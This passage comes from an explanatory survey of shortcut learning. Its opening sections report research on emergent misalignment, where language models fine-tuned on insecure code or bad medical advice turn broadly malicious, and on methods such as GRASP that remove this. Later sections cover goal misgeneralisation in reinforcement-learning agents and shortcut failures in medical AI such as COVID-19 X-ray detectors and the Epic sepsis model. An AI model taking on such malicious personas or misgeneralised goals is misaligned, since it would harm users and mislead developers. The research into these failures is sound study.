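The insecure-code result is the strongest. The task score there is the share of code completions that contain a vulnerability, so GRASP preserved the trained habit of writing insecure code while removing the broader misalignment. Ablating labelled directions from the activations during training left 0.5% of answers misaligned and lowered the task score to 84.8%. The researchers also tried GRASP's kind of projection with a direction found from labelled answers. Misalignment fell to 0.6% after one pass through the data but rose to 3.3% after two.

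The medical result is based on few cases, since 2.7% of 800 answers is about 22 and 0.5% is 4. On the financial data, GRASP limited the damage from fine-tuning, but the pretrained model still scored better than either fine-tuned model on both measures, with a right-leaning probability of 0.336 and a task score of 1.69.

### Where the extra information comes from

These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem, which showed that pooled training data cannot reveal which feature is spurious. GRASP uses more than the fine-tuning data. The size of a gradient depends on what the model learned in pretraining, so a large persona gradient reflects a difference between the fine-tuning data and the pretraining data. The two datasets act like two environments, because insecure code and malicious intent always occur together in the fine-tuning data but often occur separately in the pretraining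 data.

This comparison shows which correlation is new, but not whether the developer wants it. A company might fine-tune a model on customer-service conversations to make it use the company's unusual tone everywhere. The tone is coherent, surprising and spread across many kinds of question, so it meets all three assumptions, and GRASP would remove the tone the company wanted to teach. The data and the weight update could have been identical if the tone had been an accident of who wrote the examples.

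The third assumption therefore adds the claim that a feature is unwanted if it is unlikely under the pretrained model. This claim is reasonable for a malicious persona in a coding assistant. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that developers can inspect the strongest directions and use their knowledge of the task to decide whether to remove them.

### Why the broad behaviour wins over the narrow one

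A persona explanation leaves open why the model becomes malicious in general and not only when it writes code. Models can learn the narrow behaviour alone. The forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models that gave bad medical advice but did not give misaligned answers to general questions. The researchers trained them with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other domains. The related conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, reports that the general solution is "measurably more stable and more efficient" than the narrow one.

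A reader's comment on *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* suggests that narrow misalignment is harder to learn because the model must link the type of input to the type of output, while a change of personality applies to every input.

A small linear model shows how this could work. Let the shift towards harmful answers be $b + w m$, where $m$ is 1 for medical questions and 0 for others. Every training question is medical, so the data do not distinguish $b$ from $w$, and both always receive the same gradient. If both start at zero and the data require a total shift of 1, each ends at 0.5, and the model shifts half as far towards harmful answers on every other topic as it does on medical questions. The penalty adds the requirement that there be no shift when $m$ is 0, which drives $b$ towards zero and $w$ towards 1.

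In a real model, topics differ by degree, so the shift should be larger for prompts that resemble the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found this pattern in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure each prompt's distance from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data received more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

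The correlation is weaker evidence about individual prompts than it looks, because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the network layer where the correlation was strongest. In three of the four datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more ways to answer badly. In the fourth, insecure code, closer prompts were not more open-ended, but the relation with distance still held.

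They also found that misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when they rewrote medical advice and unusual aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. The models had apparently associated the harmful behaviour partly with the form of the examples, as Tülu 3 associated false rejections with a type of question.

Li and colleagues use these results to dispute two popular explanations. The first is that all emergently misaligned models share one internal direction. In an OLMo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 15.28%, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered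 it to 1.30%.

The second is that the model has taken on a generally evil persona. When the researchers told unmodified models to act evil, harmfulness had almost no correlation with distance on average, but the results differed widely between models. The correlation was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for OLMo, and the OLMo correlation was as strong as the one in the fine-tuned OLMo model. The comparison shows that an evil prompt and harmful fine-tuning often have different effects, but it doesn't rule out a persona that some prompts trigger more than others.

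Most of this criticism does not apply to GRASP, since it looks for a separate direction in each fine-tuning run and does not need one that all runs share. But Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite earlier work on a shared direction to justify treating the persona as a single direction, and that support is now weaker.

Emergent misalignment may also depend on accidental details of the experiments. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to restore misaligned models almost immediately. Most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in the length of the training responses. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

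### Goals that fit training but fail to transfer

The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, where agents receive rewards for their actions instead of labels. In an early example from Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which it earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so running to the end earned the same reward as seeking the coin. The agent learned to run to the end whether or not the coin was there. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent still acts competently in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

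Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents pursue when training leaves the goal ambiguous. They trained 108 agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession, with 3 million steps per stage. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, many of them new, and recorded which object it reached first.

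The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score, like a chess player's rating, and modelled the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs 89.7% of the time. Shape generally mattered more than colour, even though both described the training object equally well. Image-processing networks therefore do not always rely most on colour.

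Earlier training also affected later learning. Agents continued to favour features of the first object after training on the second, even when the two objects had no features in common. If both objects were crosses but the second had a new colour, the agents valued that colour much less than if the shapes had differed. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation. Reversing the order of the two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably, so its last training task is not enough to predict what it will pursue.

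Changing the training objective can help if training includes some levels where the two goals conflict. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares maximising the average reward with minimising the worst-case expected regret, where regret is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets. Suppose reaching the coin earns 1, and the coin is at the end of every level except one in 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end and misses the coin in that level averages 0.999, so training that only approximately maximises the average could easily produce this agent. But its regret in that level is 1, the largest possible.

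The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on randomly varied levels, though they did not always find the best policy. These methods choose levels where the agent's regret is high, so they need a generator that can produce levels where the spurious correlation fails, and a reward that scores those levels correctly. For example, if the generator always puts the coin at the end of the level, an agent that simply runs to the end has no regret.

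## Shortcut learning in medical and other deployed systems

Medical data contain many features that can act like the background in Waterbirds. Hospitals use different scanners, mark X-rays differently and treat different kinds of patients, and a network can use any of these differences that correlates with a disease. Most documented cases involve research models that never guided treatment. The best-documented exception is a warning system that hundreds of hospitals have used.

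### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks relied on. Like the earlier groups, they took their positive and negative images from different sources. Their first dataset had 408 COVID-19 images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 images without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore had an agreement rate of 1.

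The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The researchers also trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because both classes came from one region. These networks too did well on held-out images from their own source and badly on the other dataset. The Spanish positives came from several hospitals and the negatives from only one, and the positives and negatives dated from different periods.

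Simpler networks lost just as much performance. The loss also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. They checked this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, while images chosen for publication might show unusually clear signs of disease, and this difference could have explained the loss.

To see what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues mapped the pixels that most affected the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers then edited images to test the effect of such features. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive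 one. In another negative image, moving the patient's shoulders up to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700. Random patches of the same size almost always had less effect. These figures come from single examples, so they show that a marker can decide the prediction but not how often this happens.

Testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works at both. Suppose men make up 60% of patients with COVID-19 and 40% of those without it at two hospitals. A network that recognises only the patient's sex would be 60% accurate at both, so the external test would show no drop. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back at hospitals they were not trained on. Differences in how patients were positioned also carried over between their two datasets. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the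 networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

Comparing environments, as invariant risk minimisation does, would not have solved the problem. Each source in the first dataset contained only one class, so removing all information about the source would also have removed all information about the label.

These were research models. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models for COVID-19, and shortcut learning was a major reason.

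### Beer and beans in knee X-rays

A network can make better-than-chance predictions even when the image contains no core feature. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes a December 2024 study in which researchers trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks achieved an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

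The networks relied on confounding variables such as X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. Presumably, patients at different sites had different diets. Attempts to remove these cues were only marginally successful because the networks learned others instead. They could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Gradient starvation would predict this switch, since removing a strong feature leaves more of the gradient for weaker ones.

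It is implausible that people's knees show whether they like beer. But if the model had achieved the same score on a medically plausible trait, researchers could have mistaken the result for a discovery, and testing on a random held-out split would have supported it.

### Biomarkers in cancer tissue

The choice of cancer drug often depends on biomarkers, such as a mutation in a particular gene. Laboratories usually test for these directly, but researchers have also trained networks to predict them from microscope images of tissue, which would be faster and cheaper. Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) examined such research models in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer.

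Biomarkers often occur together. In colorectal cancer, for example, mutations in the gene BRAF are common in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair, so a network could predict BRAF mutations by detecting MSI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 150 of 1,000 tumours have MSI and half of those have a BRAF mutation, while only 34 of the other 850 do. A network that detects only MSI would have an AUROC of 0.80 for predicting BRAF mutations across all the tumours, but 0.5 if tested separately on those with MSI and those without it.

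Dawood and colleagues therefore measured how well networks predicted each biomarker within groups of patients who had the same status on a correlated biomarker, and within groups who had the same tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. According to Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer asked whether the results were specific to the two types of network in the original study, and the researchers responded by adding tests with TITAN, a model pretrained on 330,000 tissue images. The table gives the AUROC for predicting mutations in the gene TP53 in endometrial cancer. The networks trained on a collection called TCGA, and CPTAC is a separate one.

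| Model using TITAN's features | TCGA, all grades | TCGA, high grade only | CPTAC, all grades | CPTAC, high grade only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts one biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Predicts several biomarkers together | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The networks succeeded partly by recognising tumour grade, and the link between grade and TP53 mutations differed between the two collections. Predicting several biomarkers together helped on the new data but did not remove the problem. One of the other networks scored 0.70 on high-grade tumours in TCGA and 0.36 in CPTAC. Grade alone can't explain a score below 0.5 among tumours of the same grade, so that network probably also relied on some finer feature whose relation to the mutation differed between the collections.

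The networks had still learned something beyond grade, since they scored 0.77 on high-grade tumours in TCGA. Grade and MSI are also real properties of the tumour, unlike the letters on an X-ray, and it is reasonable to use them to estimate how likely a mutation is. But a network that confuses MSI with a BRAF mutation could lead a doctor to choose the wrong drug, because tumours with MSI often respond to immunotherapy, while those with the most common BRAF mutation need drugs that block BRAF.

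The networks also add little to what pathologists already report. Their accuracy for certain biomarkers was just over 80%, compared with around 75% from grade alone, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*. Dawood and colleagues conclude that such models can't yet replace molecular tests but could, with caution, help decide which patients to test first.

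### A sepsis warning system in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn hospital staff about patients at risk. The model is a logistic regression that calculates a risk score from each patient's record every 20 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

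*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays. The researchers compared predictions from three periods: the whole stay, the time before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and the time before staff had ordered any treatment or test that suggested they suspected it.

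| Predictions included | AUROC | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient. Blood culture orders seemed to matter most. Excluding predictions made after a blood culture order lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, while excluding those made after a fluid order lowered it only to 0.61.

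The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis. Jenna Wiens, a co-author, said in a news release that the researchers suspect some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis" (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). In a completed medical record, a treatment order predicts sepsis very well, but doctors haven't yet placed the order when a warning would be most useful. This makes the order a spurious feature in the use-relative sense, although doctors have good medical reasons for placing it. Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage.

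Some of the drop may instead come from how the study rated each stay, which was by its highest score before the cutoff. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about five hours into their stay, so the model had little data and few chances to give them a high score, while other patients typically stayed for 86 hours. But a study of the model's successor shows that an early cutoff does not always ruin results.

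Epic released a revised model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions at four health systems on 227,091 patient encounters. The new version outperformed the original at every site. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and fell by at most 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors seemed to suspect sepsis. The revision addressed several concerns about the original, changed the type of model and let each hospital tune it on its own patients, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change.

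The new test counted a patient as infected only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If doctors missed a case of sepsis entirely, a correct warning would therefore count as a false alarm.

The Michigan study measured predictions rather than patients' health, so it does not show whether anyone was harmed. The clearest problem is wasted attention, because if 5% of flagged patients have sepsis, staff would have to check about 20 to find one. Epic told *Becker's Hospital Review* that other organisations had published evidence of the model's positive impact on patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the original model. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original model, and 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new one.

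### Why there are few documented failures in use

Researchers have traced few failures of deployed systems to a particular shortcut. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because few people can find them. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients. Companies often keep their models and training data private, so an outside researcher may see that a system fails but not be able to find out why. The language models that rejected correct sums are a similar case outside medicine.

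Checking a system also requires correct labels for the patients it has seen. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that expert labels are expensive, so a hospital that adopts an imaging system probably won't have any for its own patients. In other fields the correct answer may never be known. For example, a bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

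Even large datasets can be too small to check every group. Wong and colleagues had 32,642 encounters from Michigan, but only 32 involved Asian patients with sepsis. If a model flagged 60% of these patients, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 43% to 77%. A serious failure in that group could easily go unnoticed, and dividing the patients further by age or ward would leave only a handful in each group.

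### Auditing datasets for hidden cues

Developers can look for possible shortcuts before they train a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduces G-AUDIT, an auditing tool created at Johns Hopkins University with co-authors from the US Food and Drug Administration. The tool rates recorded attributes, such as a patient's age or the hospital's equipment, on utility and detectability. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability is how well a model can infer the attribute from the input. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it rates highly on both. For example, a patient's postcode may be correlated with disease, but a network can't use it if the X-ray contains no information about it.

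One standard measure of utility is mutual information. If two classes are equally common and an attribute matches the label at the same rate in both, the attribute provides

$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits of information about the label, where $a$ is the agreement rate. An agreement rate of 0.6, like that of the patient's sex in the COVID-19 example, gives only 0.03 bits. A rate of 0.95 gives 0.71 bits, and a rate of 1 gives the full bit.

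The tool can't show whether an attribute is spurious, because genuine features can also rank high. In Waterbirds, the bird itself would rank highest on both properties, and tumour grade would rank high in the Warwick data. The tool also can't rate unrecorded attributes. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that the researchers hope developers, hospitals and regulators will use the tool.

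Other audits search the images themselves for shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to detect one cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a detector can tell the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found both cues in COVIDx, an early COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A clean result covers only the cues that the detectors were trained to detect. It also stops being valid if a developer later adds negative images from another source, because the difference between sources can create a new shortcut.

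Developers can also test a trained model by altering its inputs. *RoentMod* presents a model that edits chest X-rays for this purpose. *Mask of Truth* describes hiding parts of medical images to see whether a network needs them. Scores on the masked images gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. They did not for eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, although further analysis suggested that a shortcut could still be present. According to the same study, a map of influential pixels can highlight the correct region even when the network is using the wrong feature there.

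Audits may matter more as developers build many medical models on the same pretrained network. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which introduces software for checking the features of such networks, notes that a shortcut in the shared network can spread to every model built on it.

### Debiasing may not carry over to another hospital

Removing a shortcut from a model at one hospital doesn't guarantee that the model will work equally well for different groups of patients elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, tested this with 3,456 research models trained on chest X-rays from Boston. Some were trained with ERM, and others with one of five methods for improving fairness or robustness, including Group DRO. The researchers measured fairness by how much more often a model missed disease in one group of patients than in another.

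Debiasing worked well on held-out images from Boston. The rate at which networks trained by ERM missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several debiased networks closed this gap and performed similarly overall.

The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from other institutions. Networks that performed better overall in Boston generally did so elsewhere, but fairness carried over less consistently. For fluid around the lungs, the gaps between age groups in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For a collapsed lung, the correlation for gaps by sex and race was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of condition and patient attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

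This can happen because moving a model to another hospital affects groups differently. One network trained on X-rays from Stanford misclassified sick men and women there as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, the error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and only 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Debiasing can equalise the error rates in the training data, but those data don't show how much each group's rate will rise at the next hospital.

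The study also found that networks whose internal features contained less information about patients' age, sex or race were often the fairest at new institutions. Developers can use this to choose among networks without data from the new hospital, although it does not guarantee a fair result there. In predicting whether an X-ray was free of disease, however, networks with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in how well their predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes.

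### Local testing and monitoring

Since neither accuracy nor fairness reliably carries over between hospitals, each hospital needs to test a model on its own patients. Even after local tuning, the revised sepsis model needed an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia to flag 60% of sepsis cases. Swapping the thresholds would have caused more missed cases at Michigan and more false alarms at Emory. At 60% sensitivity, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model locally and limit repeated alerts.

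A local test must also match how staff will use the model. The original sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.87 on Michigan's patients when the test included predictions from the whole stay. A hospital that relied on that figure would have missed the problem. To find it, Kamran and colleagues had to know when staff placed each order and discard every prediction that came too late to help.

Hospitals also need to keep checking a model after they start using it, because patients, equipment and treatment all change. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* gives the example of a system that moves from a children's hospital to a general one, where it is used on adults for the first time. Dawood and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by tumour grade and by other factors correlated with the biomarker, and comparing the model with a simple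 baseline such as grade alone.

The model's effect on care makes monitoring harder. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert will be recorded as a false alarm. After the revised model was introduced, sepsis rates at the four sites stayed in line with past rates, so this effect was probably small there. But all four sites had already used the original model's alerts, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without any alerts.

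### What regulators ask for

American and European rules cover parts of this process. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for medical devices that use AI, which recommends that manufacturers describe their data, report performance for relevant groups of patients and plan how to monitor the device in use. Such guidance is not legally binding. The FDA can also approve a manufacturer's plan for future updates in advance, so that each update does not need a new review.

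The European Union's AI Act will require developers of systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices, to examine their data for possible biases, take into account the setting where people will use the system, and monitor it after release. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

Both sets of rules focus on data and measured performance rather than on which features a model uses, so a model could satisfy them while relying on a shortcut that works at all the test hospitals.
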